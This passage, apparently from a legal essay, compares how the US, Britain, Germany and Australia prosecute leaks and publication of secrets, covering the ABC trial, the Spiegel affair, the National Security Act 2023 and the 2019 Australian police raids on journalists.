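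Prosecutors also charged the source rather than the publisher in the case of Ian Brinksman, a contractor whom the FBI arrested in October for allegedly leaking CIA reports to a newsletter writer. The writer had said in a fundraising post that she published stories based on classified assessments, but prosecutors referred to her in court papers only as "Individual 1", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist*.

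Prosecutors can also charge a journalist over how he obtained material. Tim Burke, a journalist in Florida, was indicted in 2024 on 14 counts of conspiracy, wiretapping and computer fraud. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Florida journalist indicted on allegations of conspiracy, computer fraud, wiretapping* still listed computer-fraud charges as pending in October 2026. Such charges avoid the question of whether the government may punish publication, but they would not work against someone who made a discovery on her own computer.

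### Does the threat deter publishers?

White expected that "a responsible press may choose never to publish the more sensitive materials", partly for fear of prosecution. An episode in 1986 gives this some support. The CIA director, William Casey, threatened the *Washington Post* with prosecution under § 798 over a story about an American operation to tap Soviet undersea cables, and the paper eventually printed a version without the technical details. But President Reagan had also telephoned the publisher to ask for restraint, so the threat may not have been decisive.

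Later editors took larger risks. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was monitoring some Americans' international communications without warrants, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. In 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* published NSA files from Edward Snowden. Both stories concerned communications intelligence, which § 798 covers, but the government prosecuted none of the journalists. Editors at large newspapers seem to respond more to a specific argument about harm than to the statute. The evidence is incomplete, though, because nobody can count the stories that editors dropped.

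Sources probably have more to fear than publishers, since prosecutors regularly charge sources. In October 2026, the government charged the former FBI director James Comey over a ten-year-old leak. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* quotes a *New York Times* spokesman's response that such cases were "designed to discourage sources". The *Times* is an interested party, but its claim is plausible, because an official who talks to a reporter risks both her career and prison.

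The government cannot use that deterrent against an independent discovery, because there is no leaker. To punish publication, it would have to charge the author or publisher, with no broken promise or stolen document to show the jury. A lone researcher might still give in sooner than a newspaper, because she has no legal department. A call from the FBI might be enough to stop her, even if the prosecution would probably fail.

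## British official secrets prosecutions and the ABC trial

Judge Hand's ruling in Heine's case made it hard for American prosecutors to convict someone for compiling public facts. British prosecutors faced no such obstacle in the 1970s, and in 1977 they charged a journalist, Duncan Campbell, with an espionage offence for collecting information he had found largely in print.

### Sections 1 and 2 of the 1911 Act

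Parliament passed the *Official Secrets Act 1911* during a scare about German spies. Under section 1, anyone acting "for any purpose prejudicial to the safety or interests of the State" committed a crime by approaching a "prohibited place", such as a dockyard or signal station, or by obtaining or passing on information that might be "directly or indirectly useful to an enemy". The information did not have to be secret or come from the government. Parliament later amended the Act to add the words "collects, records, or publishes" and raised the maximum sentence from seven years to fourteen.

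The main safeguard required prosecutors to show a prejudicial purpose, but the Act made this easy. They could rely on the defendant's "known character" without proving any particular harmful act. If the information related to a prohibited place, the court had to presume a prejudicial purpose unless the defendant proved otherwise. In 1962 the House of Lords upheld the convictions of anti-nuclear campaigners who had planned to occupy the Wethersfield air base, and left it to ministers to decide what the state's interests were.

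Section 2 punished leaks with up to two years in prison. It covered anything that officials or government contractors learned through their work. Campbell (1988) pointed out that this included data on farm subsidies and health. Someone who received a leak could be guilty even if they published none of it. In 1972 the Franks Committee, which the government had appointed to examine section 2, recommended replacing it. Conservative and Labour governments both promised to legislate, but five years later neither had done so, according to State Research's *Secrecy and security* (1977).

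### The arrests

In May 1976 the London magazine *Time Out* published "The Eavesdroppers", an article by Campbell and an American journalist, Mark Hosenball, about GCHQ, Britain's electronic surveillance agency. *GCHQ and Me* (Campbell, 2015) describes how Campbell found the agency's listening stations. As a schoolboy he had seen the initials "CSOS" on a fence in Scotland, and he looked for them in every British phone book. He later learned from a press report that CSOS was part of GCHQ. He also had help from former American intelligence staff, whom British secrecy law did not bind. The government ordered Hosenball to leave the country.

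On 18 February 1977 Campbell and Crispin Aubrey, a *Time Out* reporter, visited John Berry, a social worker who had served in army signals intelligence in Cyprus. They recorded him for three hours. According to *ABC Case*, a page on Campbell's website, Berry's knowledge was so out of date that the interview was of little journalistic use. Police arrested all three men as the journalists were leaving, and later took every file in Campbell's home and 400 of his books.

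Prosecutors first brought section 2 charges, then added section 1 charges against each man over the interview. Campbell faced another section 1 charge for the information he had collected, and a possible total of thirty years in prison. The case was named after the defendants' initials. The University of Warwick's *The ABC Trial* describes it as the first use of section 1 against people who weren't spies, but section 1 had already been used against the Wethersfield campaigners, who weren't spies either.

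### The jury and Colonel B

The trial opened at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, in September 1978. The defence discovered that the authorities had secretly checked the backgrounds of potential jurors. A television programme then revealed that the jury foreman had served in the SAS, an army special forces regiment. The judge discharged the jury, and a new trial began in October under another judge, Mars-Jones. The Attorney General, Samuel Silkin, had to admit to the vetting and published the guidelines for it.

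GCHQ wanted its main witness to testify anonymously. The army officer who eventually testified as "Colonel B" was Hugh Johnstone, whom Campbell had already identified from army magazines. Prosecutors brought contempt proceedings against publications that printed his name, but MPs then said it in Parliament during a live radio broadcast. The House of Lords overturned the resulting contempt convictions in 1979.

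The defence used published material to show that the supposed secrets were public. One officer agreed that passers-by could see the sign outside his base but refused to read it to the jury, saying the name on it was secret.

Johnstone made a worse mistake over Berry's taped remark that "we knew" a Turkish invasion fleet had sailed for Cyprus. He assumed that this came from top-secret intercepts and testified that revealing British spying on Turkey, a NATO ally, could do exceptionally grave damage. But Berry had been in England at the time and had read about the fleet in a newspaper, so Johnstone had disclosed the secret himself. He eventually admitted that he was "not certain what is a secret and what isn't". This account comes from Campbell, who was not neutral, but The Spectator's *Interests of the State* (1978) also concluded that any diligent reader of army magazines could have found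 what Berry told the journalists.

### Why the section 1 charges failed

Prosecutors withdrew all four section 1 charges during the trial. Campbell recalled that the judge, Mars-Jones, had lost patience and demanded the withdrawal. In Hansard (1979), an MP told Silkin that Mars-Jones had called the charges inappropriate and oppressive. Silkin replied that newspapers had misquoted the judge, who had used the word "oppressive" only about making defendants prove their innocence. The prosecution had offered to carry the full burden of proof, but Mars-Jones held that the Act didn't allow it. He also refused to limit section 1 to espionage and sabotage.

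Silkin was defending his own decision, and his explanation is incomplete. A Ministry of Defence report from September 1978, which Campbell later quoted, recorded the prosecuting barrister's view that the collection charge was unlikely to succeed because there were too many published references both to Campbell's facts and to the conclusions he had drawn from them. The prosecution's own barrister therefore doubted the charge before the judge commented on the burden of proof. Because prosecutors withdrew the charge, no court ruled on whether a person could be a spy for compiling phone book entries.

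The jury convicted all three men under section 2. On 17 November Berry received a six-month suspended sentence, and the journalists received conditional discharges, which meant no punishment unless they reoffended. Mars-Jones described the information as "stale". Silkin told MPs that the judge had nonetheless taken the offences seriously, and that the prosecution would have been right even under a reformed law.

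### When does a compilation reveal something new?

The collection charge rested on the claim that an enemy could learn more from Campbell's files than from the separate facts in them. This is a version of mosaic theory, which West German courts had also adopted, and it has some merit. A phone book entry for "CSOS Morwenstow" reveals almost nothing by itself, and neither does a report that CSOS belongs to GCHQ. Together they reveal the location of a listening station, and doing this for every entry produces a map of the network.

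How much the map helps depends on who reads it. The Soviet embassy could buy British phone books and had people to read them, so Campbell would at most have saved it some work. A small armed group might have gained more, because it might never have thought to look. A compilation can also help a well-staffed intelligence service if the compiler notices a connection its analysts missed or has inside help in separating true reports from false ones. Campbell had some such help from his American sources, which makes his case a less pure example of compilation than Heine's.

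A court can't inspect a foreign government's files to find out what that government already knows. In 1978 even the British government did not know that Geoffrey Prime, who had worked at GCHQ until the previous year, had been passing GCHQ's secrets to the Soviet Union. His arrest in 1982 suggested that the Soviets, the most likely readers of Campbell's map, had much better sources. Officials are also poor judges of what outsiders can work out, because they already know the answer. Johnstone, for example, heard a remark that came from a newspaper and thought it came from an intercept.

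A better test would be to give competent researchers the public sources without the compilation and see whether they reach the same conclusions. If they do so in a week, the compilation would save an adversary with similar staff about a week. If they fail after six months, the government has a serious argument. The test is imperfect, since researchers would learn what to look for from a question such as "where are the listening stations?", and a judge would probably have to keep the results secret. But it would produce evidence about the compilation itself, whereas Johnstone could offer only his opinion.

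Even if a compilation passes this test, punishing its author leaves the original facts in print, where someone else can combine them. A conviction might have discouraged Campbell from updating his map, but the phone books would still have been available in the library.

### From Ponting to Shayler

Section 2 remained in force for eleven years after the ABC trial. In 1984 Clive Ponting, a Ministry of Defence official, sent an MP documents about the sinking of the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* during the Falklands War. Section 2 allowed a person to disclose information to someone they had a duty "in the interest of the State" to tell, and Ponting argued that he had such a duty to an MP whom ministers were misleading. The judge told the jury that the state's interests meant the policy of the government of the day, which left Ponting with almost no defence, but the jury acquitted him in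 February 1985. The acquittal showed ministers that they could not count on juries to enforce the section, though it set no legal precedent.

Campbell tested the law again in 1987 with a BBC programme about Zircon, a secret British spy satellite. He had no leaked documents. When he mentioned the name to a former Ministry of Defence scientific adviser, his shocked reaction confirmed the project's existence. The BBC dropped the programme under government pressure, and government lawyers arrived at the *New Statesman* with an order against Campbell. He left before they could serve it, and the magazine published his story the next morning. Police raided the magazine and the BBC, but prosecutors never charged him, and the BBC showed the programme a year later.

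The Official Secrets Act 1989 replaced section 2 with narrower offences covering security and intelligence, defence, international relations, information received in confidence from other governments, and information useful to criminals. In most cases prosecutors must prove that a disclosure was damaging or likely to be. Members of the intelligence services commit an offence by disclosing anything about their work, harmful or not. When other officials disclose intelligence material, prosecutors need only show that it belongs to a class whose disclosure would probably do damage, without proving that the particular document is dangerous.

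A journalist can still commit an offence under the 1989 Act by publishing a damaging leak, but only if the information came from an official, a government contractor or someone the government entrusted with it. The Act therefore doesn't cover a design that an engineer works out for herself.

David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997 and argued that he had exposed wrongdoing. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords ruled that the Act has no public-interest defence and that this did not breach Article 10, because Shayler could have taken his concerns to designated officials, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. A jury later convicted him, and he received a six-month sentence. The Lords' reasoning applies less well to outsiders, who have no employer to complain to.

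### The National Security Act 2023

Section 1 of the 1911 Act remained in force until 20 December 2023, when the *National Security Act 2023* replaced it. Defendants no longer have to disprove a prejudicial purpose. Four offences in the new Act could affect people who produce or compile information.

| Section | Conduct | Foreign link required | Maximum sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Obtaining or disclosing protected information for a purpose that the person knows, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the UK | Foreign power condition | Life |
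| 2 | Obtaining or disclosing a trade secret without authority | Foreign power condition | 14 years |
| 3 | Conduct intended or likely to materially assist a foreign intelligence service's UK-related activities | Assistance to that service | 14 years |
| 4 | Entering, approaching or inspecting a prohibited place for a prejudicial purpose | None | 14 years |

"Protected information" means "any information, document or other article" to which access "is restricted in any way" to protect the UK's safety or interests, or to which "it is reasonable to expect that access" would be restricted for that purpose. The government's *Explanatory Notes* (2023) confirm that this goes beyond classified material and includes, for example, encrypted files. They say the "reasonable to expect" wording is meant to cover secrets that someone has failed to guard properly. The definition doesn't require that an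 official ever held the information, although the examples in the *Notes* all involve people in public jobs or contractors. If a chemist in Leeds invents a nerve agent, a court could easily find it reasonable to expect restrictions on access to the recipe.

The chemist would commit the section 1 offence only if she also met the foreign power condition. She can meet it by acting for a foreign power, which can be an ally, if she knows or ought to know that she is doing so. This includes work that a foreign power pays for or collaborates on. She can also meet it by intending to benefit a foreign power, even one she hasn't identified. If she posts the recipe online because she believes in open science, she probably falls outside section 1. A prosecutor might argue that English juries may infer intention from a result that the defendant knew was virtually certain, but it would be hard to justify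 applying this to every publication that some foreign government might read.

Section 2 was written to cover private information. It applies to trade secrets, meaning information that specialists in the field don't generally know, that would lose commercial value if they did, and that its holder could be expected to protect. One example in the *Explanatory Notes* is an employee who gives a foreign power her company's "sensitive artificial intelligence technology". The offence also requires that the person lack authority to disclose the secret, so a company can publish an invention it owns.

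Section 1 differs from the spying offence of 1911 in having an important foreign power condition, although the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row considers that it essentially reproduces the older offence. Prosecutors could not have met that condition against Campbell merely by showing that he wrote articles for British readers. Section 4 has no such condition, and "inspecting" a prohibited place includes photographing it and studying other people's photographs of it, even from abroad. An amateur who maps military bases from satellite pictures could therefore face a charge similar to Campbell's, although prosecutors would have to prove that she knew, or ought to have known, that her purpose was prejudicial.

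Parliament extended the law again in July 2026 with the National Security (State Threats) Act. The Act makes it an offence to obtain "material benefits", including information, from organisations that the government has designated for threatening activity on behalf of foreign powers. Journalists feared that talking to a source in such an organisation would become a crime. Wiggin's *National Security Act* (2026) says Parliament responded by adding a defence for anyone who had a reasonable excuse for receiving the information.

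### Cases since 2025

Some early uses of the 2023 Act had little to do with information. Scottish Activist Legal Project's *National Security Act 2023 Guide* (2026) describes two activists who blocked the entrance to an arms factory in Edinburgh in 2025 and were fined £250 after police charged them with unauthorised entry to a prohibited place. But in July 2025 a jury convicted Howard Phillips under section 3 for trying to help Russian intelligence. He had offered personal details about Grant Shapps, a former defence secretary, including his home address, to undercover British officers he believed were Russian agents. Section 3 doesn't require the information to be an official secret, so it can cover a home address.

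A much more prominent prosecution under the old Act failed. In 2024 prosecutors charged Christopher Cash, a parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, a teacher, with passing information to China between 2021 and 2023. Both men denied it. Because the alleged offences predated the 2023 Act, prosecutors had to use section 1 of the 1911 Act and show that the information could be useful to an "enemy". The Court of Appeal had recently interpreted "enemy" to include a country that posed a current threat to national security. Prosecutors dropped the case in September 2025, saying that the government had not given them evidence that China posed such a threat at the time of the alleged offences.

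Christopher Berry said afterwards that his reports drew on public information and political conjecture. Under the 2023 Act, prosecutors would not have needed to call China an enemy, but a section 1 charge would have required them to show that the reports contained protected information. They could have avoided that requirement by charging him under section 3, under which even public facts can count as assistance to a foreign intelligence service.

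## The Spiegel affair and German state-secrets law

In October 1962, West German prosecutors accused the news magazine Der Spiegel of treason over an article whose publisher insisted that every fact in it had already appeared in print. Prosecutors could answer that defence with mosaic theory, which holds that a compilation of public facts can itself be a state secret. The Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest criminal court, had already accepted the theory in cases against spies.

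### The article and the raid

*Der Spiegel* had a circulation of about 500,000. Its cover story in the issue dated 10 October 1962, "Bedingt abwehrbereit" ("conditionally ready for defence"), described how the Bundeswehr, the West German armed forces, had performed in the NATO exercise Fallex 62, and concluded that it was not fully prepared for an attack. The article also opposed giving the Bundeswehr nuclear weapons and called for stronger conventional forces, against the views of the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss. Conrad Ahlers was the responsible editor.

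Federal prosecutors opened an investigation within a day or so and asked Strauss's own ministry whether the article had revealed secrets. The civilian official who wrote the ministry's opinion said that it had. On 23 October, during the Cuban missile crisis, a judge issued warrants against Ahlers and the magazine's publisher, Rudolf Augstein.

Police entered the magazine's offices in Hamburg and Bonn on the evening of Friday 26 October. In Hamburg they sealed 117 rooms and sent home all but about ten of the staff, who were allowed to finish the next issue. Seven prosecutors and at times about fifty police officers searched the building until 25 November. The magazine still came out every week, with help from other publishers.

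Police arrested Ahlers at night in his hotel in Spain, where he was on holiday. Strauss at first denied any involvement, then admitted telephoning the West German military attaché in Madrid to urge the arrest. The interior minister conceded that this was "somewhat outside of legality". Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told parliament on 7 November that the country faced an "abyss of treason". On 19 November the five ministers from the Free Democrats, his junior coalition partner, resigned and demanded that Strauss go. Strauss lost his post in December. Augstein stayed in custody for 103 days, until 7 February 1963.

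Even the magazine's defenders mostly attacked the authorities' conduct. In *Landesverrat*, Schmid (1962) complained that hardly anyone had questioned the offence of treason itself, and that people crossed themselves, so to speak, when it was mentioned.

In October 1964 prosecutors charged Augstein, Ahlers and an army colonel. On 13 May 1965 the Federal Court of Justice refused to put the two journalists on trial. The court accepted that the article might have revealed some real secrets, but saw no way to prove that the men had knowingly risked doing so. It did not decide whether mosaic theory applied to the press.

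The raid's more realistic purpose was to find the magazine's sources, because the issue had gone out eighteen days earlier and the article could no longer be kept secret. Strauss told parliament that his ministry was less interested in editors than in its own leaks.

### Four judges against four

Augstein's company had complained to the Federal Constitutional Court three days after the raid began. Almost four years later, the judges split four to four. Under the court's statute, they could not find a violation in a tie, so the magazine lost.

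In the *Spiegel-decision* (1966), all eight judges of the Federal Constitutional Court agreed that the treason laws were constitutional, even when prosecutors used them against the press. They also agreed that the security these laws protected included the country's free and democratic order, in which citizens constantly judge what the government does, including its military policy. Courts therefore had to weigh what a potential enemy could learn from a publication against what voters could learn from it.

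Four judges thought that the authorities had failed to do this. They thought mosaic theory might suit spies but not journalists, because gathering scattered facts and connecting them is a normal part of journalism. They added that exposing a military weakness might do more good than harm in the long run, since public pressure would force the government to repair it. They also criticised the ministry's opinion, whose author had relied on a press officer with a small archive to check for earlier publications and had testified that even "a thousand advance publications" could not have matched the article's explosive effect. They also considered the search disproportionate.

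The other four did not defend mosaic theory. They noted that, on the evidence the investigating judge had, 24 of the 41 suspect passages had very probably not been published before. He could therefore suspect the magazine of revealing ordinary secrets without relying on the theory.

The first group's argument is persuasive for an article on defence policy. A foreign general staff learns as much from a magazine as from a spy, but the magazine also informs the voters who pay for the army. Like the public-debate argument in Strasbourg, this argument is weaker for an engineer who publishes a missile design.

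### What parliament changed in 1968

Parliament rewrote the treason laws in June 1968. *Schriftlicher Bericht des Sonderausschusses für die Strafrechtsreform* (Arndt, Diemer-Nicolaus and colleagues), the special committee's report on the bill, cited the 1966 judgment as a reason for separating journalists from spies, whom the old law had covered with the same offence. Although the magazine's complaint had failed, it helped to produce a law much closer to what the magazine's lawyers had wanted.

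Section 93 of the Criminal Code now defines state secrets as facts, objects or findings that are accessible only to a limited group of people and that must be kept from a foreign power to avert a danger of serious prejudice to Germany's external security. The main offences and their current penalties are as follows.

| Section | Conduct | Secrets covered | Maximum sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
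| § 94, treason | Giving a secret to a foreign power, or publishing it in order to harm Germany or help a foreign power | Any state secret | 15 years, or life in especially serious cases |
| § 95, disclosure | Publishing a secret, or giving it to an unauthorised person, without that purpose | Those kept secret by an official agency or at its request | 5 years, or 10 in especially serious cases |
| § 96, obtaining | Obtaining a secret in order to commit treason or disclosure | The same as for the intended offence | 10 years for treason, 5 for disclosure |
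| § 97, negligent danger | Disclosing a secret and negligently causing the danger | Those kept secret by an official agency or at its request | 5 years |

Under sections 94, 95 and 97, prosecutors must also prove that the disclosure caused a danger of serious prejudice to external security.

The reform did not expressly abolish mosaic theory. Section 93 still includes "findings", the word the theory had relied on, since its supporters counted the assembled picture as a new finding. But the secret must now also be accessible only to a limited group. A prosecutor would find it hard to show this if any competent reader could assemble the same picture from a library, but would have a better argument if the work took rare expertise.

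Section 95 gives a journalist further protection because she can violate it only by revealing something that an official agency has kept secret or had others keep secret. A picture that nobody in government had put together would not qualify. The theory might still be used against her if a ministry was keeping the same picture secret.

Prosecutors no longer need mosaic theory against most spies, because Section 99 makes it a crime to work against Germany for a foreign intelligence service, even if the information involved is not secret. The committee that drafted it had in mind services that study a country's entire potential. A person who gathered public facts about German aircraft factories for such a service could be convicted, whereas Judge Hand reversed Heine's conviction for sending similar reports to Germany.

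Parliament also limited the protection of illegal secrets. In 1931 a German court had sentenced Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the weekly *Die Weltbühne*, to eighteen months in prison over an article on covert military aviation, which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. Under section 93(2), facts are not state secrets if they violate the free democratic order, or if they breach arms limits and are kept secret from Germany's treaty partners. A journalist may publish such facts, but section 97a still punishes anyone who passes them secretly to a foreign power.

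### From *Cicero* to Netzpolitik

Officials who disclose lesser secrets commit a separate offence under section 353b. For decades prosecutors could pursue journalists by accusing them of aiding the official. In 2005 the magazine *Cicero* quoted a confidential federal police report on the terrorist Abu Musab al-Zarqawi. Police searched its Potsdam offices that September on suspicion that the magazine had aided the unknown leaker.

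The Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) ruled for *Cicero* in February 2007. It held that the authorities may not search a newsroom solely or mainly to identify a source, even if the journalists are formally suspects. It also held that publishing an official secret is not enough by itself to justify suspecting a journalist of aiding the leak. By then, prosecutors had dropped the case against the editor in return for a 1,000-euro payment. Adamski (2007), in *Pressefreiheit*, saw the ruling as building on the *Spiegel* judgment. This time a clear majority of the judges sided with the magazine.

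In 2012 parliament went further and passed a press-protection statute. Under it, journalists who only receive, process or publish a secret no longer act unlawfully as accomplices under section 353b. The statute also made it harder to seize material from journalists suspected of taking part in a crime. But the exemption for accomplices doesn't cover the state-secrets offences, so a prosecutor could still investigate a journalist by alleging treason.

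In 2015 the website Netzpolitik.org published part of the domestic intelligence service's 2013 budget and its plan for a new internet surveillance unit. The service argued that the documents contained state secrets, and the federal prosecutor general, Harald Range, opened an investigation into two of the site's bloggers. The Justice Ministry concluded that the documents did not contain state secrets. On 4 August the justice minister asked the president to retire Range. A few days later prosecutors closed the case, saying that they now agreed with the ministry, so no court ruled on whether the documents contained state secrets.

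In *Rekonstruktion eines Staatsgeheimnisses*, Dietrich complained that neither side had given reasons, and he examined the documents himself. Budget plans of this kind are normally stamped "secret", but he concluded that the published extract was no longer a state secret because press reports in 2014 had already revealed its substance. The surveillance plan was stamped only "confidential", a lower classification. However, earlier reports had left out its detailed staffing figures, which could help foreign services judge the strength of German counter-espionage. His analysis therefore gave stronger grounds for protecting the surveillance plan than the budget extract.

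As of Dietrich's 2016 article, the legal definition of a state secret had not changed since 1968, and parliament did not extend the 2012 exemption to state secrets after the Netzpolitik affair. The main later change was the European Union's Media Freedom Act, which since August 2025 has restricted searches and surveillance aimed at journalists' sources in every member state. The Act does little for an author who has no source to protect, and governments may still use these measures for an overriding public interest, normally with a judge's prior approval.

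### Private knowledge as a state secret

German law has no general requirement that a state secret come from the state. Dietrich explains that a secret's legal status depends on whether access is in fact limited and whether secrecy is needed, not on an official stamp or an official wish to keep the information secret. Arndt and colleagues preferred this approach to one based on formal classification because it lets a court review the need for secrecy.

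A private discovery can therefore be a state secret. Germany's Patent Act confirms this, since it requires the patent office to prohibit publication of any invention that is a state secret within the meaning of section 93. That rule would make little sense if an inventor's own idea could never qualify. The definition resembles the American "born secret" doctrine but isn't confined to nuclear weapons. A German court must also find a danger of serious prejudice to external security, whereas the American definition of Restricted Data depends on the subject of the information.

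Suppose an engineer in Kiel works out on her own how to track German submarines, and nobody else knows how. Her method is probably a state secret. If she sells it to a foreign navy and this endangers German security, she commits treason under section 94, even though she has never worked for the government or seen a classified file.

If she posts her method online out of a belief in open science, section 94 does not apply, because she doesn't intend to harm Germany or help a foreign power. Section 95 doesn't obviously apply either, because nobody in government has kept the method secret. *Disclosure of state secrets and negligently causing danger*, a translation of section 97, shows that this offence is also limited to secrets kept "by an official agency or at its behest". Parliament added this condition mainly with the press in mind, but it also protects an independent discoverer.

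The defence ministry could try to remove that protection by asking her to keep quiet. If she agreed and later published, prosecutors could argue that she had been keeping the method secret at an official agency's request. If she refused at once, the law's wording would favour her, since nobody would have kept the method secret on the ministry's behalf. If the navy had already discovered the same method and kept it secret, she would be revealing an official secret without knowing it. Prosecutors would then have to prove that she had at least accepted that possibility, and they failed to prove something similar against Augstein and Ahlers.

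The *foreign power* requirement also leaves a gap. A recipe for a poison that mainly interests domestic criminals is not a state secret, however dangerous it is. Dietrich would count the Islamic State, which held territory when he wrote, as a foreign power, but his argument would not extend to a lone attacker.

The Criminal Code also applies these offences to acts committed abroad, whatever the local law. But a foreign researcher who publishes the engineer's method in their own country faces little practical risk, because countries rarely extradite people for political offences such as treason.

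## Australian secrecy offences and the 2019 police raids

Since the *Cicero* ruling, German journalists have had constitutional protection against police searches aimed mainly at identifying a source. Australian journalists had no equivalent protection when federal police searched a reporter's home and a broadcaster's headquarters on successive days in June 2019. The reporter successfully challenged the warrant for her home, and the broadcaster's challenge failed. Neither court decided whether the government could punish journalists for what they had published.

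### The implied freedom of political communication

Australia's constitution doesn't guarantee free speech, but it requires members of Parliament to be "directly chosen by the people". In 1992 the High Court inferred from this that voters must be free to discuss politics. When someone challenges a law on that ground, judges ask whether it burdens political communication, whether it has a legitimate purpose, and whether the burden is proportionate to that purpose.

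This implied freedom limits the laws that Parliament can make, but it isn't a personal right, so a journalist can't sue the police for violating it. She has to argue that the statute they relied on is invalid or that a court should read it narrowly. The freedom also covers only communication about government and politics. Howard Morland could have invoked it, because he described the H-bomb as part of an argument about nuclear secrecy, but a chemist who posted a recipe for a nerve agent without any political argument probably could not.

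In 2003 a Federal Court judge relied on the implied freedom of political communication to strike down a regulation that barred public servants from disclosing any information about public business, however harmless, without permission. The government wrote a narrower regulation, which a judge in Canberra upheld in 2008.

Australian judges have also been reluctant to protect government secrets by injunction. In 1980, eight years before the High Court refused to enforce Britain's claim over *Spycatcher*, Justice Mason ruled that embarrassment to the government was not enough reason to protect leaked defence and diplomatic papers as confidential information. He still stopped two newspapers from printing them, because the government owned the copyright. The copyright argument would not work against a private researcher, who normally owns the copyright in her own paper.

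### From the Crimes Act to the Criminal Code

Until 2018 the main secrecy offences were in the Crimes Act 1914. Section 70 punished officials who disclosed information without authority and also applied to government contractors, according to the law firm Maddocks. Section 79, headed "official secrets", also covered outsiders who received or passed on such information. The basic offences carried up to two years in prison.

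A 2018 Act replaced both sections with Part 5.6 of the Criminal Code and rewrote the espionage offences. The most relevant provisions are:

| Section | Who can commit it | Conduct | Maximum sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 122.1 | Officials and contractors | Communicating "inherently harmful information", such as classified or intelligence material | 7 years |
| 122.2 | Officials and contractors | Communicating information in a way that harms Australia's interests or is likely to | 7 years |
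| 122.4 | Current and former officials | Communicating information from their work in breach of a duty under another federal law | 2 years |
| 122.4A | Anyone else | Communicating information that came from an official or contractor, if it is classified secret or top secret, or if communicating it does specified kinds of damage | 5 years |
| 91.2 (espionage) | Anyone | Making any information available to a foreign principal, such as a foreign government, with intent to prejudice national security | 25 years, or 20 if the person was only reckless |

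Section 122.4 was meant to be temporary. Hundreds of federal laws impose duties of secrecy without setting a penalty, and section 70 had made it a crime to breach them. Julian Leeser, an opposition MP, described section 122.4 in Parliament as a transitional measure to keep those duties enforceable. The section was due to expire in December 2023, but Parliament has extended it three times. The Commonwealth of Australia Gazette's *Acts of Parliament assented to* (2026) records that the latest extension received royal assent on 29 June 2026, the day the section was due to lapse. It now expires on 29 December 2026.

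Journalists have a defence under section 122.5(6) if they were working in the news media and reasonably believed that publishing the information was in the public interest. They can't use it if they published the identity of an intelligence officer or acted to help a foreign intelligence service. The defence applies only to the secrecy offences, so a journalist accused of espionage or of receiving stolen documents would need a different one. An independent scientist who posts a leaked report on her own website might not qualify, because she would have to show that she was in the business of reporting news.

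### What police were looking for

On 29 April 2018 the *Sunday Telegraph* published an article by its political editor, Annika Smethurst, headlined "Let Us Spy on Aussies". She reported that senior officials had discussed letting the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic spy agency, collect intelligence on Australian citizens. The paper printed images from secret government correspondence.

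Thirteen months later, on 4 June 2019, the Australian Federal Police spent about seven hours searching her home in Canberra. They copied material from her mobile phone and took it away on a USB stick. Because she had published the article before Part 5.6 came into force, the warrant relied on the old section 79(3).

The next day police searched the Sydney headquarters of the ABC, the national public broadcaster. In July 2017 the ABC had published "The Afghan Files", a series by Dan Oakes and Sam Clark about possible unlawful killings by Australian special forces in Afghanistan. The series drew on hundreds of pages of secret defence documents that David McBride, a military lawyer, had given them. McBride thought commanders were investigating soldiers too aggressively, whereas Oakes thought the killings were the story to report.

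The police suspected McBride of theft and of disclosing military information, and Oakes of receiving stolen property and unlawfully obtaining military information. John Lyons, an ABC executive, described the search live on Twitter. Officers went through 9,214 files and left with a much smaller selection on USB sticks, which they agreed to keep sealed while the ABC considered a challenge.

Police carried out both searches to gather evidence for possible prosecutions. The searches could not have kept the stories secret, because both stories had been public for over a year. Police also didn't need the second search to identify the ABC's source, McBride, because they had arrested him nine months earlier.

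### Two challenges to the warrants

The ABC's case was decided first, in February 2020. In *ABC v Kane (No 2)*, Justice Wendy Abraham of the Federal Court rejected every argument against the warrant. The ABC argued that the official who issued it had given too little weight to the protection of journalists' sources. Abraham held that the statutory protection for sources applied to evidence in court and did not prevent a search. She also rejected the ABC's claim that the warrant was too broad, finding that its conditions, read together, made clear enough what officers could take.

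The ABC argued that the Constitution's implied freedom limited the power to issue a warrant against journalists. Abraham held that the legislation already contained enough safeguards to be proportionate. The ABC did not appeal.

Smethurst and her employer went directly to the High Court. In April 2020, all seven judges in *Smethurst v Commissioner of Police* found her warrant invalid because the police had misdescribed the offence and had not explained precisely enough what they were investigating. The warrant referred to a document whose communication "was not in the interest of the Commonwealth", but section 79(3) mentioned the Commonwealth's interest only in an exception for people who had a duty to pass the information on.

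Smethurst also asked the Court to make the police give up or destroy the copied material, but it refused, 4–3. Three of the majority judges held that she had not identified a legal right that would justify such an order, although she could sue for damages for trespass. The fourth, Justice Nettle, gave more weight to the public interest in investigating a possible crime. The dissenters thought that police should not be allowed to keep data they had obtained through an unlawful search.

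The dissenters had the better argument. A warrant is supposed to limit what the police can learn as well as where they can go, and damages for trespass do little to restore the confidentiality of a reporter's messages. Australian judges can also admit unlawfully obtained evidence if they think the benefit outweighs the harm, so prosecutors might still have used the copied data against her.

The two results depended largely on how carefully the police had drafted each warrant. After *Smethurst*, the police could still have applied for a new warrant that described the offence correctly. Smethurst had also asked the High Court to declare section 79(3) invalid under the implied freedom, but the judges did not need to consider this because they had found a simpler defect in the warrant.

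### Who was prosecuted

The police announced in May 2020 that they would not charge Smethurst. In October federal prosecutors decided not to charge Oakes. They thought there was a reasonable prospect of convicting him on some charges, but they decided that a prosecution would not be in the public interest, partly because of the role of journalism in a democracy. The following month an official military inquiry reported credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan.

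McBride, by contrast, pleaded guilty after a judge refused in November 2023 to let him argue that his duty as an officer had allowed him to disclose the documents in the public interest. In May 2024 he received a sentence of five years and eight months for two counts of unlawfully communicating information and one of theft, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Secrecy Provisions Amendment (Repealing Offences) Bill 2026* (2026).

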